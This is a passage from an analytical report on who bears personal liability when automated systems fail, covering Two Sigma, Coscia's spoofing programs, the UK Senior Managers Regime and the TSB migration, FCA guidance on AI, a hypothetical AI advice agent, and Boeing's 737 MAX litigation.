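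Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Wu received about $23 million for one year, spent part of it on a Manhattan apartment, and, when the firm found out about his earlier changes, made more to hide them. Each of the three charges carries up to 20 years in prison. Reuters reporter Stempel wrote that Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024 and that he was a fugitive when the charges became public, so no court had tested the allegations.

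The SEC's settlement penalised two of Two Sigma's companies but no executive. The SEC had also been examining whether a rift at the top had left the firm unable to make basic management decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says*. Such a rift could help explain why a known weakness lasted four years. The founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, stepped down as joint chief executives in 2024, but their departure followed a long public quarrel, so it is poor evidence that anyone punished them over the models.

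If Wu did what prosecutors allege, he deserves most of the blame and is not a moral crumple zone. But his guilt wouldn't excuse the people who could have restricted access to the models in 2019.

### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia founded and owned his firm, Panther Energy Trading, so no layers of management separated him from its software. In 2011 he commissioned two programs to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which Congress had banned in 2010. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand and the price moves in his favour.

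In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal judge, Ripple (2017), describes one round of copper trading. Coscia offered five contracts for sale at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. He then placed large orders to buy, at prices rising to $3.2750. This looked like a surge in demand, and his five contracts sold. Next he placed an order to buy five contracts at $3.2750 and large orders to sell a total of 184. The price dropped, he bought his five, and the programs cancelled the large orders.

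A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the round earned 5 × 25,000 × $0.0005, or $62.50, in about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his orders were real and anyone could have accepted them. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The trading records looked bad for him because, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled but only 0.08% of his large ones. Still, a pattern of trades doesn't directly show what a trader was thinking.

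The prosecutors also had testimony from Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs. Park said Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when another trader began to fill one, or once the small order had gone through. At the appeal hearing, Ripple cited Park's testimony as critical evidence of intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

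When regulators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." That answer might have protected an executive several levels above the programmers, but Coscia had given the instructions himself, and Park told the jury what they were.

The software also made Coscia easier to prosecute. A trader who cancels orders by hand can claim to have changed his mind each time, but Coscia had set the rules for cancelling before he placed any orders.

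The jury convicted him on all counts in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. It was the first conviction under the spoofing law, according to A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that the same appeals court later upheld convictions in another spoofing case and rejected the argument that spoofing is like bluffing about one's negotiating position.

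### Why the owner went to prison

| Firm | Main evidence about individuals | Penalty on the firm | Personal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Eight employees' assurances that it complied | $12 million | No charges from the SEC |
| Wedbush | Exchanges' inquiries to an executive | $2.44 million | Two executives paid just over $85,000 in total |
| Citigroup | Years of warnings, addressed to the firm | About £61.6 million | None announced with the fines |
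| Two Sigma | Changes to models, allegedly by Wu | $90 million | Researcher charged |
| Panther | Owner's instructions to his programmer | $2.8 million, jointly with the owner | Owner jailed for three years |

Intent explains most of the difference. Coscia wanted his software to mislead other traders, whereas nobody at Knight or Citigroup wanted the erroneous trades. Fraud requires intent, so prosecutors had little basis for fraud charges in those two cases. They would have had just as little if a clerk had misread an order, so the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that automation protected anyone.

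Regulators need much less proof, so it is harder to explain why they also left the senior people alone. All these firms had plenty of records, but the warnings at Citigroup went to an institution where many people shared responsibility for trading controls, and the assurances at Knight helped the chief executive. Records exposed an individual when they connected that person with a particular fault, as Park's testimony did with Coscia and the exchanges' inquiries did with Fillhart.

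A leader's distance from the code also matters, though perhaps less than it seems. Coscia could speak directly to his programmer. At Knight, word that one server in eight had the wrong code would have had to pass through technicians, reviewers and senior managers to reach the chief executive, but no one reported it. Yet Bell and Fillhart answered for their firm's violations because they supervised the business that lacked controls, whether or not they understood its software.

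People who work closely with the code aren't necessarily blamed either. In 2019 prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. The judge dismissed one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and the prosecutors dropped the case. Coscia's instructions were direct evidence of what he intended, but it was hard to prove that Thakkar knew what Sarao intended.

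Large organisations also separate their leaders from wrongdoing when people trade by hand. Traders on JPMorgan's precious metals desk spoofed for years by entering and cancelling orders manually. The bank paid $920 million in 2020, and a jury convicted Michael Nowak, the head of the desk, in 2022 after former colleagues testified against him. Nowak was more senior than Wu but well below the chief executive, and prosecutors charged nobody at the top of the bank.

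A more specific certificate might make senior leaders more accountable. Knight's chief executive could sincerely believe that his firm complied with a long and technical rule. If the certificate had required him to state whether the router would stop automatically once the firm passed its capital limit, he would have had to ask someone, and the correct answer was no. He could still have relied on a subordinate's mistaken assurance, but an investigator would then have had one false statement about one control and the name of the person who made it.

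## The UK Senior Managers Regime and AI

Knight's chief executive signed one certificate covering all the firm's market controls. Britain's Senior Managers Regime is more specific, dividing a financial firm's work into areas and making a named executive personally accountable for each. Parliament created it to stop responsibility from being spread across committees, well before AI agents became a concern.

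### After the 2008 crisis

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a public rescue. In 2012 the regulator at the time fined Peter Cummings, the executive who had run the bank's corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him from the industry, but it took no action against the chairman or the chief executives he had worked for. The next year a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

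Parliament responded with new rules meant to hold top bankers to account, according to The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown*. The rules took effect for banks on 7 March 2016 and were later extended to insurers and most other financial firms.

### Names, duties and the burden of proof

Every senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person is in charge of. Larger firms also draw up a map showing how the statements fit together, so that a task assigned to nobody should be visible before anything goes wrong.

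Two duties build on these documents. A conduct rule requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements. The duty of responsibility, which is set out in statute, lets a regulator penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity in which it happened, and the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Neither duty requires intent, so the standard is close to negligence. A senior manager who makes a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail can also face a criminal charge and up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors are not known to have used this offence.

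Under the original duty of responsibility, which Parliament passed in 2013, if a firm broke a rule, the responsible executive would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. Banks objected, and the government abandoned this provision before it came into force. The regulator now has to prove that the executive failed to take reasonable steps.

This change matters more for AI than it did for lending. If nobody can reconstruct why a model behaved as it did, the missing evidence hurts the side with the burden of proof. Under the 2013 version that would have been the executive, and now it is the regulator. But the regulator needs to prove only what a competent manager would have done, which doesn't always require explaining the model.

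### TSB's migration weekend

The regime's main technology case involved ordinary banking software. TSB had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015 and planned to move TSB onto a British version of its own system. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run it with 85 subcontractors, none of which had a contract with TSB.

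TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the migration and the relationship with SABIS. He knew the supplier unusually well because he had run its Spanish company before joining TSB in October 2015.

TSB moved most of its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and lasted at least eight months. TSB could not realistically go back to the Lloyds system.

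In December 2022 the two British financial regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. The bank had also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

### The supplier's letter

A few services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had moved to the new platform before the main weekend, and each move ran into problems. Abarca co-wrote a report on them in October 2017, but TSB didn't formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest.

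On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS said "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It had asked its four most critical subcontractors for confirmations only the day before, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its option of staying on a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the confirmations had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

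Abarca never asked for an updated letter. On 17 April he signed an attestation for the board that devoted one paragraph to SABIS and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The other executives signed the same attestation without that paragraph. The board received a 972-page memorandum on whether to proceed, but its papers did not include the letter.

The authority concluded that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions, and that Abarca had relied on it without checking whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' assurances. The Bank of England, which the authority belongs to, added that he should have considered whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. He could therefore have avoided the breach by asking which tests were unfinished and insisting on seeing the results, without understanding every line of the software.

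In April 2023 the authority fined him £81,620. It started with 15% of his annual income of £777,357, about £116,600, and deducted 30% because he settled. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes this as the first action against a senior manager for breaching the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. The fine was roughly five and a half weeks of his gross pay, and much less than Cummings had paid under the old system, which Parliament thought too weak.

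### Why nobody above him paid

The authority's notice concerns only Abarca, but it suggests why no other individual was held responsible. His statement of responsibilities covered the migration, and TSB's records assigned him the relationship with SABIS. The board and the other executives relied on his attestation, and it would be hard to blame a director who had never seen the letter for misreading it.

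That isn't a complete defence, because a director could have asked for the letter, which was in an electronic data room with the rest of the evidence. In October 2017 the board had received a monthly risk report stating that TSB still couldn't understand the risks in SABIS's services. Almost a month before the board approved the new plan, TSB had publicly announced that it would migrate in early 2018, which probably made it harder to recommend another delay. Abarca was responsible for the supplier, but the people above him shared responsibility for the timetable.

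The chief executive, Paul Pester, lost his job in September 2018, a few months after the House of Commons Treasury Committee said it no longer had confidence in him. So political pressure reached a more senior person than the regulator's penalty did, although the regime existed to make such penalties reach the top.

Unlike the employees who reassured Knight's chief executive, Abarca paid a penalty for his assurance. This is an improvement because an executive who signs for a system now has a reason to check it, but Abarca's signature still helped protect the people above him.

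### How many people

At least three senior bankers have been fined for conduct since the regime began: Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower; Abarca in 2023; and Iain Hunter, a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, in 2024. Only Abarca's fine was about technology. A full count of people penalised under the regime would be higher, since the FCA also supervises tens of thousands of smaller firms. Counting them is hard because some cases concern conduct rules that apply to nearly all staff.

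Investigations are much more common than penalties. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, and 16 into other people covered by the rules, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Many investigations properly end without a penalty, so this doesn't prove that the regulators were lenient, but it does mean that an executive is more likely to face a few unpleasant years under investigation than a fine. Two of the three people in the list of penalties were chief executives, which is a better record than in the HBOS case, though neither was penalised for a failed system.

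### "On the hook"

The regulators say the same rules cover AI. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records David Geale, an FCA executive director, telling MPs that "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime". The committee's chair suggested this would mainly be the chief executive and the chief risk officer. Geale agreed, but said it could also be the head of a business unit.

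He also said that "I did not understand it" is not a defence, and cited earlier action against a high-cost lender that hadn't adequately understood its algorithm. When an MP asked whether the regulators had ever intervened because a firm's managers weren't managing its AI properly, Geale knew of no case. He thought the regime was already making firms cautious. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether the regime was deterring firms or most of them hadn't yet trusted AI with anything important. A Bank of England official had told the same hearing that about 70% of firms' AI uses were low-impact.

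The Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, one of the report's main conclusions was that the regulators were not doing enough to manage AI's risks. The MPs wanted practical guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers must have about AI systems.

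The replies came out on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank all rejected the "wait and see" label and said that existing rules already applied to AI. Both sides had a point. A general duty to take reasonable steps covers AI and doesn't go out of date when the models change, but an executive can't tell from it how many tests are enough.

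### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive who was about to leave. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, sorts uses of AI into five levels by what is left for people to do.

| Level | The person's role | How well the regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Effectively |
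| 2. Collaborator | Works alongside AI | Effectively |
| 3. Consultant | Decides after AI recommends | Effectively, if people really challenge the recommendations |
| 4. Approver | Authorises what AI has prepared | Responsibility is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | Watches while AI acts within limits | Responsibility is clear, but meaningful control is hard to demonstrate |

Mills found that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and he agreed that it still applied. He argued that personal liability could even restrain an AI arms race, because individuals can't treat fines as a cost of doing business as easily as firms can. At the upper levels, he thought people might not be able to fully control what an AI system does, or the regulator might not be able to work out who was really responsible. He told Healthcare and Protection that lawmakers had designed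 the framework for decisions made and approved by people, and that "AI changes this".

He proposed clearer guidance on reasonable steps, backed by continuous monitoring and testing after a system goes live. For agents that act on a customer's behalf, he also wanted verifiable instructions with limits that the customer can revoke. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* concluded that the regime itself would not change. The firms praising the regime have seldom faced enforcement under it.

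### Whether the guidance has appeared

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Latham & Watkins, in a summary included in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), describes the guidance as help with applying the existing framework. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reports that the guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers. This warning closely resembles the finding against Abarca, who was "over-reliant" on his supplier's letter.

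The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

So the FCA formally met the deadline, but it probably didn't give the MPs what they asked for. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the October paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects. The page on agents appeared six days later, but it repeats that senior managers are responsible without settling how much they have to do.

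### An adviser that changes every week

Suppose an investment firm's AI agent advises customers on their savings. No human checks each recommendation, so this is Mills's fifth level. The supplier updates the model every Monday. One update makes the agent ignore credit-card debt, and it starts telling people paying 25% interest to put their spare cash into a share fund. It advises 10,000 customers that week, and 100 of them get this bad advice.

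The firm has probably broken the rule that advice must suit the customer, regardless of who caused the fault. It is harder to judge whether the head of advice, a senior manager, took reasonable steps.

The senior manager has to know that the model changes weekly, because a test passed in March proves little about the version running in June, but she doesn't have to know why it began ignoring debt. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee that knowing when a model has changed is the key thing and among the most difficult. She should also know what earlier updates broke, which mistakes would hurt customers most and who can switch the agent off.

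Her decisions about testing are the easiest to judge. Suppose her staff read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week. If 1% contain the fault, the staff have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. Reading 300 would cut that to about 5%, but the customers would already have received their advice. It would be cheaper to keep a set of invented customers, some with expensive debts, and test every update on them before release. If an update fails, the firm can keep using last week's version, an option TSB didn't have.

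The firm should record which version of the system advised each customer, or it may never find the 100 people. It should also keep a record of the test results, any unresolved failures and who approved the release. These records could be used against the head of advice, but they are also her best protection if the tests were sensible.

If she had only an email from the supplier saying it expected no problems, she would be in much the same position as Abarca. If the update had passed her tests on customers with debts and her staff had caught the fault by Wednesday, the regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Tests that left out debt would be hard to defend at a firm that advises people on their savings. Not having been told about the weekly updates would be a poor excuse, because finding out was part of her job. No regulator has announced a case like this, so these conclusions apply the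 TSB reasoning and are not settled law.

The answer also depends on how the firm has divided the work. The head of advice may be responsible for the product, the chief information officer for the supplier's contract and the chief risk officer for the testing rules. TSB split responsibility for outsourcing between two senior managers, but its records clearly showed that Abarca was responsible for SABIS. The problem of many hands recurs if no statement of responsibilities covers model updates, because all three executives can then say that they took reasonable steps in their own areas.

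### Opaque models and delegated paperwork

Critics object that managers can't assess models that even their builders don't fully understand. Mutton told MPs that only 34% of financial firms in a survey reported fully understanding the models they used. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, replied that the level of understanding required should depend on the stakes, and that firms can test a model, limit it and give it a kill switch. Jessica Rusu of the FCA said she would judge an AI model as she would any other, by comparing its inputs with its outputs.

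Chris Coghlan, one of the MPs, told the witnesses that when he audited an investment bank's models of complex mortgage debt in 2007, he "didn't have a clue" what was in them. Hall explained that the models had assumed borrowers in different places would not all default together, which they then did. This is a problem for the FCA's reply, because a model like that can pass every comparison of inputs and outputs for years.

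A manager who can't understand a model can still start with fewer customers and smaller sums, or refuse to release it. It is therefore fairer to hold her responsible for deploying the model than for each thing it does, but only if she can really refuse. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, she may be little more than a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

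The other objection is that senior managers will delegate the paperwork and collect signatures. TSB had more than 40 reports from consultants as well as the huge memorandum. The Prudential Regulation Authority answered that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and it fined Abarca for treating an assurance as evidence. His case established that an executive can't simply rely on a supplier's letter, but it left open how far a chief executive can rely on an executive's assurance. Macfarlanes wondered whether a future case might hold a senior manager liable for failings by the people below them.

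## Company directors and officers: the Boeing 737 MAX

British regulators could fine TSB's Carlos Abarca for carelessness. Carelessness is seldom enough to make an American director liable, and outside finance no general law assigns each part of a company's work to a named executive. Prosecutors, regulators and shareholders rely on a criminal doctrine for people in responsible positions, a duty of oversight owed to the company, and securities law on misleading statements. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders used the oversight duty and the SEC used securities law. Nobody used the criminal doctrine, which mainly covers food, drugs, medical devices and pollution.

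### Guilty because of the job

Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo, New York, that relabelled and resold medicines, some of which were mislabelled or too weak. Prosecutors charged him under the federal food and drug law without showing that he knew about the shipments, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that managers can at least find out about such dangers, while customers can't.

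In 1975 the court applied the same rule to John Park, president of a much larger company, Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse and then in a Baltimore one, and wrote to him. He relied on subordinates to deal with the problem, but the inspectors found rodents again, and he was fined $250. The court held that a jury can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. The executive's main defence is that he was powerless to prevent it.

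Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Fines are usually small, but a first offence can carry up to a year in prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son whose egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak. But prosecutors did not claim the men knew the eggs were contaminated.

### Why carelessness isn't enough

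Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears disputes about directors' duties. In the 1996 Caremark case, the court said that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about serious risks reaches them. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the state's supreme court said that directors breach that duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job.

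Plaintiffs need to prove bad faith because Delaware lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have one. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders can usually bring it only if they show that the board can't judge it impartially, for example because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

For years these suits nearly always failed. Then in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, which the court called "mission critical". A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the oversight duty to officers, for their own areas of responsibility.

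The listeria outbreak also led to criminal charges against Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse. After a mistrial on fraud charges, he pleaded guilty in 2023 to a food-safety misdemeanour that didn't require proof of intent, and paid $100,000. The case didn't involve an automated system.

### One sensor

The placement of the 737 MAX's engines tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving part of the tail, without any command from the pilots. They could reverse the movement with a switch, but a few seconds later MCAS would start again.

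Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its pilots had countered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, more than 20 times. Their manuals did not mention it. After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and how to cut power to the motor it used to move the tail. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power but couldn't move the tail by hand because the plane was flying too fast. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

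American judges have described the cause of the crashes differently. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes them to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS, which draws attention to whoever kept MCAS out of the manuals. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, also emphasises that the software depended on a single faulty sensor, which draws attention to the people who designed and approved the software. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn, so its behaviour was as foreseeable as that of Knight Capital's router.

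### The technical pilot

A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots needed to move from an older 737 to the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, was responsible for giving that group accurate information. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleges that he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it. According to the department's later criminal charge against Boeing, a Boeing employee wrote "Delete MCAS" in a January 2017 email to the FAA about the agency's training report. The FAA removed the report's references to MCAS, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials then left it out.

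In January 2021, Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecution in return. The department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* blames two technical pilots and states that the misconduct was not "facilitated by senior management". It also estimates that Boeing gained $243.6 million by avoiding simulator costs. BloombergQuint's column *Were Boeing's Max Woes Really Not Pervasive?* calls it hard to believe that the two pilots acted entirely for their own reasons. The size of the saving supports that doubt, though it doesn't prove that an executive told anyone to mislead the FAA.

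The agreement protected Boeing but not its employees (Michigan Public, 2021), so prosecutors could still have charged executives. They charged only Forkner. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours (Koenig, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). One juror suggested that the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", Flying reports. That fits the government's agreement with Boeing, which says that other employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change. With so many people involved at Boeing and the FAA, it was hard to prove that one man had deceived the agency.

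None of this settled who was to blame for relying on one sensor. The criminal charge concerned what Boeing told the officials who set training requirements, so even a conviction would have left the design decision unexamined.

### The chief executive's press release

A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved. The release highlighted parts of an Indonesian government report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured readers that the MAX was safe. According to the SEC (2022), it didn't disclose that an internal review had found MCAS to be an ongoing safety issue, or that Boeing was already redesigning it.

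With help from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, the dead pilots nearly became a moral crumple zone. But Muilenburg had approved the wording of the press release himself, which made him easier to penalise. The SEC also objected to his statement to analysts and reporters, six weeks after the second crash, that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification. In September 2022 he agreed to pay $1 million and Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, both without admitting or denying the findings.

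The SEC said in its announcement that Muilenburg knew about the safety issue, but in its orders it found only negligence, which is easier to prove than intent to deceive. It was therefore able to penalize Boeing's former chief executive when no one at the top of the company had been punished under criminal law. The penalty was for what he told investors, not for the aircraft.

The board removed Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019, and he lost his job that December, leaving with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. The SEC's later penalty against him was less than 2% of that. Kevin McAllister, who headed the commercial aircraft division, had lost his post in October. Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, had been the board's lead director during both crashes.

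### The directors and their insurers

The shareholders' suit came closest to examining what Boeing's leaders had done about safety. The shareholders alleged that none of the board's five committees was specifically assigned to oversee aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned safety in connection with the MAX between its development and its grounding. Zurn's 2021 ruling took these allegations as true, as judges must at that stage.

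That was enough to allege that the board had completely failed to set up a safety reporting system. Zurn also held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that directors ignored red flags. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) places those red flags between the two crashes. But she dismissed the claim against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue it. The directors therefore faced a possible trial after the officers, who were closest to the engineering decisions, had been dismissed on procedural grounds.

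The parties settled before trial in November 2021 for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing, a sum that JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* calls "staggering". The directors' insurers paid it, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

Companies buy liability insurance for their directors and officers. Delaware law stops a company from reimbursing directors for what they pay to settle a claim brought on its behalf, since the company would be funding its own compensation, but it allows the company to buy insurance that covers such payments. Policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final court ruling. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before a judge finds bad faith, and so do plaintiffs, who might otherwise win a judgment that the insurer refuses to pay.

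Directors occasionally pay settlements with their own money. In 2005, ten former directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, agreed to contribute $13 million. Boeing's directors instead agreed that the company would maintain a safety committee, appoint directors with relevant expertise, give the board regular safety reports and separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. These changes made the next board much harder to sue, though they may also have made flying safer.

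### The end of the criminal case

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year criminal agreement was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets, never put the bolts back, and kept no record of the removal.

In May 2024 the government found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed the following May, required prosecutors to drop the case. It required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety.

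The agreement places a few duties on individual leaders. The directors must meet families who want a meeting. After two years, the chief executive and other officers must certify that Boeing kept its promises. This certification carries more risk for its signers than the one Knight's chief executive signed, because the agreement makes it a statement to the government under the federal false-statements law, so knowingly lying in it would be a crime.

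O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. FlightGlobal reports that he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but thought he had no authority to reject it for that reason. The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

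Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in August 2026, in a civil case over the death of Mick Ryan, a UN worker on the flight (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A Chicago jury awarded his family $29 million (AFP, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). Accepting responsibility helps families get paid, but it usually limits a trial to the amount of damages. Jurors then have little reason to hear who decided to rely on one sensor or which executives knew about it.

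### Two boards before one judge

Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors and officers over the door plug. The same judge dismissed the case on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

| | Before the MAX crashes | Before the door plug blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular process, the shareholders alleged | Discussed at every meeting |
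| Immediate cause | Software acting on a faulty sensor | Missing bolts |
| Harm | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Oversight suit | Allowed against directors, then settled | Dismissed |

The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings that the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor records. Zurn held that these reports mostly showed directors doing their job. She accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and called the warnings yellow flags at most. She also held that directors may judge business risks for themselves but may not choose to break the law. The production targets that the shareholders called reckless were a business decision, and Boeing had delayed them several times.

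The board knew that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and directors learned from a 2023 report that efforts to stop this had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". The board also knew that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and formal compliance notices. In the ruling, Zurn gave them little weight because nothing showed that directors knew exactly what they were about. Under a constructive-knowledge test, a court could have expected directors to ask, but the bad-faith standard lets them benefit from not asking unless they avoided the answer on purpose.

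Boeing's own lawyers, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress the value of detailed records of an engaged board. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, note that bad-faith claims are hard to plead even after events that make headlines. This standard is fair to directors who read and question reports, but it may also reward a board that collects reports and does little with them.

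The board's reporting system, not automation, explains why the two suits ended differently. The shareholders in the earlier case would have had much the same argument if a mechanical part had caused the crashes. The chief executive's job didn't depend on whether software was at fault either. In March 2024, less than three months after the blowout, Calhoun announced that he would step down.

### Boards that rely on AI

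Some lawyers expect AI to increase directors' legal exposure. They argue that an AI system that approves a bank's loans or controls a carmaker's vehicles is as mission-critical as food safety was at Blue Bell, so a board that never discusses it risks a suit like the one in 2021. The argument is sound, but *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on such a claim by 14 May 2026. *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a ruling that month on false claims about AI, but that case concerned fraud, not oversight.

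Other recent cases show that directors still face some risk from oversight claims. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let such claims proceed in a case about the drugmaker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that the court also refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency, had ignored warnings of sexual misconduct. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first such trial involving a public company's director, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog. The parties settled on the second day.

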